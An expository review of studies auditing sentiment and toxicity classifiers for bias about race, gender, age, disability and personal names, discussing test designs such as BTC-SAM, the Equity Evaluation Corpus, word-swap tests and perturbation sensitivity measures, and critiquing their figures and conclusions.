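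They did not test this explanation directly. Another possibility is that people who do write "white" are often discussing racism, in which case the models would have learned a real association with negative text. Either way the labels are wrong, which matters to users of the classifier, but the result is weak evidence about hostility. The EEC mostly avoids this problem because it signals race through first names. Kohankhaki and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups in wrongly negative labels were smallest in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the newest models in the study.

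### Test sentences written by language models

A few fixed patterns may be too narrow, so *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write thousands of varied test sentences. The user enters only a type of bias and the groups to compare, such as gender with "he" and "she". The model lists ideas that people stereotypically connect with each group, for example "leader" and "nurturer", and writes sentences around them. It then rewrites every sentence for the other groups, so each test case contains several versions of the same sentence.

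The language model follows further instructions to add variety by replacing words with synonyms, rearranging sentences and inventing new topics. It also turns some sentences into their opposites, because 78% to 93% of its first attempts were positive. The program discards a case if the rewritten version is identical to the original, which happens when the sentence never mentioned the group. Two of the researchers then read the remaining cases and removed another 635.

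This method used ChatGPT-3.5 to generate sentences and produced 5,898 test cases. The sentences average 22 words, compared with 7 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), and use about 5,700 different words, compared with 135 in the EEC.

Kardkovács and colleagues tested 14 popular sentiment models on the cases. A model fails a case if its label changes between two versions or its score changes by more than 0.2. The table gives the average failure rates, next to those for the EEC and for CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote about stereotypes.

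| Type of bias | Groups in BTC-SAM | EEC | CrowS-Pairs | BTC-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 4.7% | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| Age | 3 | – | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| Disability | 4 | – | 31.4% | 20.5% |
| Religion | 4 | – | 12.2% | 17.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | – | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Nationality | 5 | – | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| Race | 5 | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.2% |

Failure rates for different types of bias are not comparable because cases with more versions have more chances to fail. A gender case has two versions, which form one pair, but a nationality case can have five, which form ten pairs, and a case fails if any of its pairs does. This could also explain why BTC-SAM finds more failures than CrowS-Pairs for religion and nationality, since CrowS-Pairs never has more than two versions. The gender figure for BTC-SAM is also doubtful, because it does not match the 11.2% average of the separate results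 for the 14 models.

The best evidence Kardkovács and colleagues offer in reply to Seshadri and colleagues is a set of cases in which rewording a sentence changed the result. One model treated "he" and "she" alike in a sentence that began "He immersed himself in coding", but not in a version that began "Immersed in coding, he effortlessly created intricate algorithms". On average, about 51 cases with changed words and 8 with changed structure exposed a difference in a model that the original sentence had not, only about 1% of the cases of each kind. Some of these may be accidents, since more attempts turn up more failures, and many of the changed words reversed the meaning of the sentence. Varied wording finds faults that fixed templates miss, but Kardkovács and colleagues have not shown that it gives a more stable assessment of a model.

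Using a language model to write the sentences also loses some of the control that templates provide. In one test case for religion, an elderly pastor enjoys "delicious soup" at a church during a Ramadan celebration, and in the other version an imam enjoys "delicious biryani" at a mosque, so a change in the score could come from the food. Swapping names in sentences written by people avoids this problem and keeps the language natural.

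BTC-SAM and the EEC also detect different faults. A classifier that scored every sentence about women 0.02 lower than the matching one about men would be clearly biased by Kiritchenko and Mohammad's standard, but it would pass every BTC-SAM case if no label changed. A classifier with large, random errors would fail many BTC-SAM cases but show no significant bias on the EEC. BTC-SAM counts failures in both directions together, so its failure rates don't show which group a model favours.

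The DistilBERT film-review model shows how much results depend on the test sentences. It fails only 3.0% of BTC-SAM's nationality cases, the lowest rate of all 14 models, even though its model card has a warning about countries. This is partly because Afghanistan is not among the five nationalities tested, and probably also because BTC-SAM's sentences express clear feelings, with words like "mouth-watering" and "remarkable" that determine the label whatever the nationality. "This film was filmed in ___" has no such words, so the model's label can vary only with the country name. The DistilBERT model also has only two labels, which gives it fewer ways to fail than models with many emotion labels.

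Kardkovács and colleagues' figures for gender only weakly support their claim that the test sets largely agree on which models are more biased. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between failure rates on the EEC and on BTC-SAM is 0.38, too low to rule out chance. FinTwitBERT, a classifier for financial tweets, has the highest failure rate on the EEC (24.6%) but the fourth lowest on BTC-SAM (7.2%). Twitter-roBERTa has the lowest rate on the EEC (1.3%) and a middling one on BTC-SAM (10.9%).

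Bias tests for general-purpose language models also disagree about which models are more biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias about occupations on ten recent models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, with a coefficient of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Only one of the ten tests measured sentiment, so the figure does not apply directly to sentiment classifiers. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants the least biased model should test the candidates on sentences like those they will classify, instead of relying on a published ranking.

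## Words for old and young in fifteen sentiment tools

Anyone who wants to use a sentiment tool to measure attitudes to ageing should first test it on writing about ageing. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 15 popular tools this way in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. Their main test word, "old", is harder to audit than a name or a nationality because it also describes phones, traditions and friendships.

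### Swapping "old" for "young"

The sentences came from a blog community of older people, many of whom write to challenge negative views of ageing. Díaz and colleagues collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments from 2004 to 2016 and sampled sentences containing "old". They kept only those about people or ageing, which excluded uses such as "old movie" and "32-year-old", and dropped any that mentioned youth or had complicated grammar. This left 121 sentences, such as "Old age is worth waiting for". They then made a copy of each sentence, replacing "old", "older" or "oldest" with "young", "younger" or "youngest".

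Running all 242 sentences through the 15 tools gave 3,630 labels, each positive, neutral or negative. As in any swap test, the rest of the sentence cannot favour either word. A regression then estimates the effect of the swap on the odds of a positive label against a neutral one:

ln(*P*(positive) / *P*(neutral)) = *a* + *b* × young + terms for the kind of tool

Here "young" is 1 for the changed sentences and 0 for the originals. A matching equation covers negative labels.

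The swap went in one direction only, and it could produce odd sentences such as "Young age is worth waiting for." Awkward wording probably doesn't explain the main finding, though, because Díaz and colleagues report similar results for 558 sentences they wrote themselves.

### What the 66% refers to

Díaz and colleagues report that sentences with "young" adjectives were 66% more likely to be scored positive than the same sentences with "old" adjectives (e^*b* = 1.66, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.11). Swapping the adjectives had no significant effect on negative labels.

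Strictly, 1.66 is an odds ratio. By the published coefficients, the odds of a positive rather than a neutral label are 0.76 for "old" sentences, and the odds of a negative rather than a neutral label are 0.70. The probability of a positive label is therefore 0.76 / (1 + 0.76 + 0.70), or 31%. For "young" sentences it is 44%, which is 13 percentage points, or about 42%, higher.

The figure also applies to only one kind of tool. The regression lets the effect of the swap vary with how a tool works and with whether its makers validated it on social media. The 1.66 belongs to word-list tools validated on other text, which are five of the fifteen. (One of them is VADER, although its makers designed it for social media.) The same calculation for the other kinds gives these shares of positive labels:

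| Kind of tool | Validated on | With "old" | With "young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Other text | 31% | 44% |
| Word list | Social media | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on labelled text | Other text | 40% | 39% |
| Trained on labelled text | Social media | 24% | 20% |

So on average the trained tools did not favour "young". The regression by Díaz and colleagues doesn't support their claim that tools validated on social media are more biased. Those tools gave fewer positive labels to both versions of the sentences, and the effect of the swap was, if anything, slightly smaller.

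In separate regressions for each tool, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to label the "young" sentences positive. The swap multiplied the odds of a positive label by about 2.6 in SO-CAL, a word-list tool, and by 4.1 in SentiWordNet, which combines a list with training. SentiWordNet labelled nothing neutral, so its odds compare positive with negative. One tool was more likely to label "young" sentences negative.

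A plain word list can score "old" and "young" differently only if it has an entry for at least one of them. The 121 sentences then test the same few entries repeatedly, and mainly show how often an entry changes a sentence's label. Anyone who uses such a tool can learn nearly as much by looking up the two words. The 3,630 labels are therefore weaker evidence about sentiment tools in general than a reader might expect from their number.

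### Words that only imply age

Many words suggest an age without stating it. To find some, Díaz and colleagues took the 500 most common English adjectives and did arithmetic on their word vectors. In one set of vectors, "stubborn" minus "young" plus "old" gives "obstinate", while "stubborn" minus "old" plus "young" gives "courageous". As a control, they used the word nearest to the original adjective, which for "stubborn" was also "obstinate".

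They repeated this with ten sets of GloVe vectors and put the words into three patterns, such as "The ___ woman wrote an amazing novel". With "man", "woman" and "person" as the nouns, this produced 135,000 sentences and about two million labels. Compared with the control words, the "older" words lowered the odds of a positive label by 9% and the "younger" words raised them by 9%. Twelve of the 15 tools scored the "older" words significantly less positively, and nine scored the "younger" ones significantly more positively. Vectors trained on tweets produced the largest differences and vectors trained on Wikipedia the smallest.

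These results provide little evidence about errors in the tools, because a tool should score "courageous", which is praise, differently from "obstinate", which is criticism. The bias is in the vectors, where a step towards "young" tends to lead to a more positive word, so it matters mainly for classifiers built on such vectors. The effects are also small, and with two million labels even a 3% change in the odds is statistically significant.

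### Removing the age words from the training data

Díaz and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from one trained classifier, Sentiment140. Its makers had labelled more than a million tweets automatically, using the emoticons in them. Díaz and colleagues used these tweets to train a simple model that gives each word a weight, ignores word order and classifies text as positive or negative. They trained one version on all the tweets, one on only the 13,781 that contained the age words, and one on the rest. They tested each version on 169 new pairs of blog sentences.

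| Training tweets | Average probability of "positive", "old" | Average probability of "positive", "young" | Extra positive labels for "young", out of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.520 | 0.587 | 23 |
| Only those with age words | 0.449 | 0.516 | 41 |
| All the others | 0.561 | 0.567 | 2 |

Training without the age tweets shrank the gap in probability from 0.067 to 0.006, which was no longer significant. The version trained on all the tweets favoured "young", so a trained classifier can have this bias. Sentiment140 had shown no significant bias in the first test, but that test used fewer sentences and counted only labels.

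The experiment was almost certain to succeed, though, because a model of this kind learns the weight of "old" only from texts that contain the word. Without those texts, "old" has no weight, so swapping it for another word without a weight changes nothing. The two remaining differences probably come from related forms such as "older", if the filter left some of them in the data.

Díaz and colleagues did not report how accurately the new classifier labels ordinary tweets, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. It is probably small on average, since they removed less than 1.4% of the data. But the classifier can no longer learn that "old" is often a complaint, as in "my phone is so old". For a company that reads product reviews, this could be a worse problem than the one the change fixes.

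The method also does not address implied age, and Díaz and colleagues warn that it may not work for models that take word order into account. Deleting labelled tweets does not erase what a model like BERT has already learned about "old" from general text. Developers also need access to the training data, and only one of the trained tools in the first test had both public data and a model that others could retrain.

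### Old friends, old cars and old women

Díaz and colleagues removed "old movie" from their test sentences by hand. A prediction profile computed from every sentence with "old" includes all such uses, so it combines different meanings of the word. An old woman has lived for many years, but an old friend may be a 25-year-old whom someone has known for a long time. The linguistics lecture notes *Semantics of Adjectival Modification* give the example of "John's old car", which usually means a car that John used to own, even if it is nearly new.

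Suppose a collection of reviews has 1,000 sentences with "old", and a classifier calls 40% of the whole collection negative (the figures are invented):

| What "old" describes | Sentences | Labelled negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, as in "old phone" | 700 | 385 | 55% |
| People's age, as in "old woman" | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Long acquaintance, as in "old friend" | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 475 | 47.5% |

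The overall share is 7.5 points above the base rate (*z* = 4.8), which would remain significant even after correcting for 1,000 words. But the share for sentences about people matches the base rate. The negative result comes entirely from sentences about objects, where the negative label is often correct because the reviewer is complaining.

Mixing the uses can also hide a fault. If the classifier labelled 40% of the object sentences and 55% of the sentences about people negative, the total would be 400 out of 1,000. The profile of "old" would then match the base rate, even though the classifier labelled sentences about old people negative more often than other sentences.

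To split a profile this way, an auditor can use a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find the noun that "old" describes. The parser should catch both "the old woman" and "the woman is old". A dictionary database can then sort the nouns into people and things. Somebody still has to read a sample, because "my old boss" usually means a former boss. They can test a phrase by moving the adjective after the verb. "My boss is old" can only be about age, so if the original phrase means something else, it belongs in another group.

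Each group also needs its own comparison. Reviewers may be kinder about staff than about batteries, so sentences about old people should be compared with other sentences about people. If they are still more negative, a swap test on that group shows whether the word itself is the cause. But splitting makes the samples smaller. With 200 sentences and a base rate of 40%, a gap has to reach about 7 points to be significant, even without a correction for multiple tests.

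Spillover from objects to people is possible even if the split gives a clean result, because most classifiers learn from all uses of a word at once, and a simple word list has a single entry for "old". Retraining the classifier without the object sentences would test for this. Díaz and colleagues report a similar test, but only in a footnote. They selected 1,550 tweets with phrases about people, such as "young man" and "older people", and a classifier trained on these gave similar results to the one trained on all 13,781 age tweets. The tweets about people therefore probably carried the negative association too, but the evidence is thin because the sample was small and the footnote gives no figures.

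Using "elderly" instead would avoid phrases about phones and cars. Cambridge University Press' *Exploring collocations* reproduces a dictionary's list of nouns that go with "elderly", and all of them refer to people or groups of people. But the word has its own skew. In *A study of the semantic preference and semantic prosody*, Jamet and Coupé (2024) counted the adjectives in front of phrases like "elderly man" in a web collection of about 36 billion words. "Elderly" men and women were often described as "frail", "vulnerable" or "missing", "older" ones as "wealthy" or "attractive", and an "old man" as "grumpy", "dirty" or "wise".

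A classifier that labels "a grumpy old man" negative may be responding only to "grumpy", so the three age words would get different profiles even from a classifier that treated them alike. Because the words differ, Díaz and colleagues also lost some detail by analysing "old" and "older" together.

### Later tests

Later studies confirm that age words can change a sentiment label, but they don't show whether newer classifiers still favour "young" over "old". *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) tested two classifiers trained on tweets from the 2018 emotion competition, using 60 templates for each type of identity. It used the Friedman test to compare scores for the age groups. The test ranks the groups within each template and checks whether some consistently rank higher.

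For the classifier with two labels, chance alone would produce age differences that large 4.9% of the time, which is weak evidence because the study tested eight types of identity. For the classifier with three labels, the probability was about one in 20 million. The evidence for differences related to disability was far stronger for both classifiers. These probabilities don't measure the size of the differences, and the published results don't give the direction of the age differences.

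The 2025 test by Kardkovács and colleagues compared "teenagers", "middle-aged" and "elderly" people. The share of age cases that changed a model's output ranged from 2.3% for Twitter-roBERTa to 23.2% for dejanseo/sentiment. For three small language models, it was between 4.4% and 10.2%. As with the test's other types of bias, these rates don't show which group fares worse.

Some of the sentences are also poor tests of age. In one, an elderly man on a European tour has "a new lease on life", and the paired version changes him to a "teenager man". In another, a teenager keeps to rituals he has followed "all his life". A model's score might reflect the strangeness of these sentences rather than the age word.

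The clearest recent evidence that models treat old age more negatively than youth comes from a task other than sentiment classification. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had 17 models choose an emotion for each image, once in the role of an older person and once in the role of a young one. In 746 cases a model chose an unpleasant emotion only as the older person, compared with 239 only as the young one. The shift was significant in 13 models and was mostly towards sadness and fear. A "retired" role that gave no age produced the same pattern, so the association extends beyond explicit age words. However, a model that chooses sadder emotions in the role of an older person may still correctly classify the sentiment of a sentence about older people.

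Models do not favour the young in every task, either. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers.

The 2018 result should still hold for the word-list tools wherever people use the same versions, since a published list changes only when somebody edits it. To learn whether it holds for current trained classifiers, someone would have to repeat the swap of "old" and "young" on real sentences and report which word scores more positively.

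Even that test would miss one kind of ageism. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) read stories written by three language models and found that even cheerful ones sometimes presented an older person's achievements as surprising. A classifier would probably label the sentence in the title positive, which would be correct about its tone. The prejudice is in "despite", which implies that older women are seldom eager for change.

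## Disability words in social media posts and test sentences

Most research on disability words checks whether a tool scores a harmless sentence as negative because it contains a word such as "blind". TextBlob, for example, gives "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.5. This fault is cruder than prejudice in a cheerful story, which is hard to test for. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) reports the TextBlob pair and tests the same terms in real posts and in sentences written for the study.

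### The same terms in tweets and in templates

Venkit and Wilson, who work at Pennsylvania State University, collected 2,020 posts and comments from Reddit's disability community and 53,454 tweets that mentioned disability in one week of July 2021. They kept only simple sentences about disability in general, 70 from Reddit and 141 from Twitter. In each they replaced "disability" or "disabled" with twenty other terms:

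| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clinical | autism spectrum disorder, attention deficit disorder, depression, hearing loss, visual impairment |
| Common on social media | autistic, deaf, blind, physically handicapped, mentally handicapped |
| No disability | neurotypical, allistic (not autistic), non-disabled, enabled, visually enabled |
| Ordinary adjectives | ordinary, presentable, tall, stout, muscular |

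This produced about 4,200 sentences. This half of the study is also a swap test because all the terms appear in the same posts, so the writers' tone can't explain differences between the groups of terms.

For the other half, Venkit and Wilson put the same terms into ten templates. Five express no feeling, such as "I am a ___ student" and "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden". The other five add an emotion, as in "My ___ friend made me feel" followed by "ecstatic" or "enraged". They called the result the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments, or BITS. The number of sentences is given as 1,560 in the paper's main text and 1,126 in its abstract.

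The table subtracts the average score with ordinary adjectives from the average score with disability terms, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Tool | Clinical, tweets | Clinical, neutral templates | Social media terms, tweets | Social media terms, neutral templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| TextBlob | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| DistilBERT | −0.17 | −1.45 | −0.15 | −1.13 |

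The results from social media posts and test sentences always agree in direction. This is almost guaranteed for VADER and TextBlob, because each tool looks up the same word entries in a tweet as in a template.

DistilBERT's results are more informative, and its gaps vary greatly in size. "I am a ___ student" averages 0.61 with an ordinary adjective and almost −1 with a disability term, because nothing else in a neutral template could decide the score. When the template also names an emotion, the gap shrinks to −0.24 for clinical terms and −0.18 for the social media terms, close to the gaps in tweets. Templates are unreliable in other ways too, but here they at least exaggerate predictably, since one word counts for more when the rest of the sentence expresses less.

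DistilBERT gave tweets with clinical terms an average score of −0.64. The same tweets still averaged −0.47 when those terms were replaced with words like "tall", so most of the negative score came from the rest of the tweet or from the model's general tendency to give negative scores.

The Reddit results add little. The published Reddit averages for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT match VADER's averages on individual BITS templates to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

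### Results by service in "Automated Ableism"

Two years later, the Penn State group published a follow-up, *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023). They added control sentences without any group term to BITS so that they could measure how much a term changes the score. BITS now had 1,920 sentences, including 420 of these controls. They tested four sentiment tools and two versions of Toxic-BERT, a toxicity detector, and averaged the change in score for each group. A term has an unfavourable effect if it lowers the sentiment score or raises the Toxic-BERT score.

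| Tool | Clinical | Social media terms | No disability | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google Cloud | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Toxic-BERT, original | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are significantly biased against disabled people. The BITS evidence is weak for Google's service, because ordinary adjectives lowered its scores slightly more than disability terms did. The service did somewhat worse on the real posts, giving sentences with clinical terms an average score of −0.09 and sentences with ordinary adjectives −0.03.

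Disability terms raised toxicity scores more in the version of Toxic-BERT trained to be less biased than in the original. Half of that version's increase for the social media terms comes from "mentally handicapped", which many style guides reject, so the wording may explain some of the increase.

The changes for single terms are more revealing than the group averages:

| Term | VADER | TextBlob | Google Cloud |
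|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | +0.01 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Hearing loss | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Blind | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.02 |
| Visual impairment | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autistic | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Attention deficit disorder | −0.57 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Depression | −0.47 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

VADER lowers the score for "hearing loss" but not for "deaf", evidently because its word list includes "loss" but not "deaf". TextBlob does the reverse. An average over "disability terms" hides these differences. Two people with the same hearing may describe themselves differently, one as deaf and the other as having hearing loss, and which description gets the lower score depends on the tool.

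The follow-up is weak confirmation of the first study because the two probably share their data. Its dates are a year later, but its numbers of Reddit posts, comments and finished sentences are exactly the same. Some figures also conflict. DistilBERT's changes for single clinical terms average −0.33, but the published figure for the clinical group is −0.13. On the real posts, TextBlob's average is 0.05 with clinical terms and 0.32 with terms for people without disabilities, although neither kind of term affects its scores on BITS. TextBlob uses a word list, so terms that have no effect on BITS cannot have one on the posts, and one of these numbers is probably wrong.

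The paper's results most likely come from the plainer adjectives of 2021, although it lists "good" and "great" among its ordinary adjectives. Including those two words would make the comparison unfair, but they alone would raise VADER's average on neutral sentences by about 0.2, and the published change is only 0.04.

Fetzer's *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* (2023) reports that the researchers concluded the bias comes mainly from the models, not from the conversations. The swap design supports this for the gaps between terms, because the posts stay the same. It is much weaker evidence on whether posts about disability are negative in general. The control sentences scored close to neutral on average, but they came from about 200 short sentences that the researchers had picked for simplicity.

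### Recommended and discouraged phrases

Style guides advise writers to say "a wheelchair user" rather than "wheelchair-bound". In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested whether following such advice leads to better scores. They used the guidelines of three American organisations to sort 56 phrases into recommended and discouraged ones. Then they took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and subtracted the original score from the new one.

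Perspective API, a Google service, scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average and discouraged ones by 0.057. Much of that difference is desirable, since the discouraged list includes slurs.

Google's sentiment service separated the two lists less well, with average changes of −0.04 and −0.06. The averages also conceal some odd results:

| Type of disability | Recommended | Discouraged |
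|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| No disability | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The phrase "a person with Down's syndrome" lowered the score by 0.14, while an old slur for the same people lowered it by 0.01. Perhaps the slur was too rare in the training text for the model to learn anything about it. For four of the twelve types of disability, the recommended wording scored worse than the discouraged wording.

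"A person without a disability", in the bottom row, lowers sentiment by 0.05, slightly more than the average recommended phrase for a disabled person. So a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 may come from replacing a pronoun with a longer phrase. Only the larger drops, such as those for Down's syndrome, mobility and chronic illness, are good evidence that mentioning the disability itself lowers sentiment.

As with DistilBERT, very short sentences give far larger effects. Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. In the Reddit sentences, recommended phrases for deaf people raised the score by only 0.03. The short sentences are still realistic, because people do introduce themselves in one line. Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition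 Period*, so the test can't be repeated after that date.

### What the training comments were about

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a cause in a public collection of online comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, had released for a competition. About 405,000 of the comments were labeled for mentions of disability. Of these, 4,889 mentioned mental illness, and people had judged 21% of those toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. This imbalance, which is the same kind that Dixon and colleagues found for "gay", could explain the high score for "I am a person with mental illness".

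The researchers compared the vocabulary of these comments with that of comments that did not mention mental illness. As expected, words for treatment were more frequent in the comments that mentioned it, but so were "homeless", "guns" and "drugs". "Homeless" was more strongly associated with these comments than "treatment" or "help" was.

These associations are somewhat inflated. To balance the sample, the researchers repeated randomly chosen toxic comments until there were as many toxic comments as harmless ones, so each toxic comment appeared almost four times on average. This added no evidence and gave extra weight to whatever hostile commenters write about. The 21% figure does not depend on this step.

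The comments can't explain the results for "deaf" or "blind", because the three other types of disability each had fewer than 100 mentions, too few to teach a model much. Hutchinson and colleagues found another possible source in BERT's initial training on general text. They had BERT complete sentences such as "A person in a wheelchair is ___" and scored the suggested words with Google's sentiment service. For phrases about mobility, 35% of the suggestions were negative, compared with 18% for "a person without a disability". The figure for Down's syndrome was only 9%, although the sentiment service itself reacted to that phrase most strongly, so one model's associations with a condition don't reliably predict another's.

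### Is "I have chronic pain" negative?

Both BITS and the phrase study treat any drop in the score as a fault. That is reasonable for "deaf", because a person can be deaf and content. But pain is unpleasant by definition and depression is a disorder of mood, so a classifier might be right to lower the score for a sentence such as "I have chronic pain".

Scoring "pain" as negative is easiest to defend when the aim is to learn how people are doing. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) collected about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people and had three language models write posts in the role of a disabled person. VADER labelled 53% of the real posts negative, but it labelled between 96% and almost 100% of the imitations positive, depending on the model. "Pain" was among the words that most clearly distinguished the real posts, along with "job", "doctor"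 and "school", while the imitations favoured "community", "journey" and "inclusion". Bombieri and colleagues argue that such relentless cheerfulness also misrepresents disabled people. Scoring "pain" as neutral would similarly make real complaints look milder.

The 53% figure needs some caution. About 200 of the posts came from a forum on depression, and VADER lowers the score for the word "depression" regardless of how the writer feels. The real writers were also often asking for help, whereas the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves.

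Someone who writes "I have chronic pain, so I'd like a seat near the door" is making a request. The first clause describes a lasting condition and may express no feeling at the time of writing. If a sentiment classifier scores it as negative, people who have to mention their condition will repeatedly get lower scores than people who don't. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that disabled people are more likely to write about disability, so a site that deletes comments with high toxicity scores would silence them disproportionately. A site that asks writers to reconsider such comments would imply that their descriptions of themselves are offensive. Mentioning an illness is clearly not toxic, because being ill isn't rude. Whether it should count as negative sentiment is less obvious, but a company that relies on the score might count the customer who wants the seat as dissatisfied.

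As with "Her grandfather went blind", the right score for "I have chronic pain" depends on whether the score should measure the situation or the writer's feeling. The sentence describes a bad situation but expresses little or no feeling. A pain clinic that follows its patients' messages may want to measure the situation, while a researcher who studies attitudes to disabled people needs to measure the feeling. A score meant to measure the situation can still be wrong, for instance when "pain" outweighs everything else in "I have chronic pain, but today was wonderful".

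This affects how to read BITS, which includes "depression" among its clinical terms and counts every drop as bias. Leaving that term out changes VADER's average for the group from −0.25 to −0.20, so the finding still holds. An audit can also avoid the dispute by using sentences whose wording makes the feeling clear. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* used equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative templates, such as "As a ___, I feel hopeful" and "Being ___ makes life really hard". Disability still affected the classifiers' results more than any other kind of identity in the test.

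### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer sentiment models still have trouble with disability. In the 2025 test by Kardkovács and colleagues, the failure rate was higher for disability than for any other type of bias, including religion and sexual orientation, which had the same number of groups to compare.

Evidence on large language models comes mostly from related tasks. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models pairs of questions, one general and one about people with a particular disability, and scored the tone of the answers with VADER. Depending on the model, between 50% and 62% of the answers about disability scored at least 5% lower than the paired general answers. Random variation alone would produce a figure somewhat under half. The answers also presumably repeat the names of conditions, some of which VADER scores as negative, so these results are weak evidence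 that the models answered in a harsher tone.

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) had 130 disabled people rate the toxicity of 200 comments from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with those of three moderation services and four language models. Twenty-five of the comments were not hostile to disabled people, including personal statements such as "I can't wear masks due to a cardiac issue". Disabled raters gave these 25 an average of 2.6, and the moderation services gave them between 1.3 and 2.2, so there was no sign of the over-flagging that Hutchinson and colleagues feared. However, the sample is small, and some of the comments had nothing to do with disability.

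The services underrated the hostile comments, scoring them between 3.3 and 4.0, while disabled raters averaged 7.1. The language models came closer on toxicity, but when Phutane and colleagues asked them to rate prejudice against disabled people, some overrated harmless comments. Disabled raters gave 1.3 to a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur and hurts people with dwarfism, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 6.6 and Llama 3.1 6.0.

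The most recent test found no clear disadvantage for disabled people. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models from Chinese companies on 421 hate-speech templates, each filled in for seven groups. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than the same statements about other groups. None of the four missed statements about disabled people more often by a margin large enough to rule out chance. Differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared when the models were tested on the same sentences for each group. But the test doesn't measure sentiment scores, and a sentiment classifier can score "I am blind" as negative even when a hate-speech classifier correctly labels it harmless.

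## Names of people, and the opinions of those who labelled the data

People can reasonably disagree about whether "I have chronic pain" should lower a sentiment score. Names are easier to judge, because a name usually expresses neither praise nor blame. "I hate Katy Perry" conveys the same feeling as "I hate Taylor Swift". Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, gave four such sentences to a toxicity classifier, which scores from 0 to 1, and a sentiment classifier, which scores from −1 to 1:

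| Name after "I hate" | Sentiment score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Katy Perry | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Taylor Swift | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Rihanna | −0.60 | 0.69 |

Each classifier should give all four sentences the same score. "I hate Rihanna" was rated the least toxic of the four but also the most negative, so the two classifiers had not simply learned the same biases.

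### Swapping names in real comments

Speer tested names in sentences written for the purpose, as did Kiritchenko and Mohammad. Prabhakaran and colleagues used real comments, 1,000 each from Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. Every comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". They replaced one pronoun in each comment with each name in turn from a list of controversial public figures, compiled from how often editors changed those people's Wikipedia pages. Comments that already contained names would have reflected the culture and background of the people named.

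Three measures summarize what happens to the scores. In the invented example below, Ada and Ben are celebrities, and each score is a classifier's probability that the comment is negative.

| Comment | With the pronoun | With "Ada" | With "Ben" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cancelled the show | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| I can't stand her | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| He waved to the crowd | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
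| She arrived late | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The score sensitivity of a name is the average change in score when that name replaces the pronoun. For Ada it is (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.07, and for Ben it is −0.02.

Score deviation measures how much a classifier's scores vary with the name in a comment. For each comment, the researcher takes the standard deviation of the scores across all the names, then averages the results over the comments. With only two names, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so the four comments give 0.06, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, and the score deviation is 0.045. Prabhakaran and colleagues also report the score range, which is the average gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores. Here it is 0.09.

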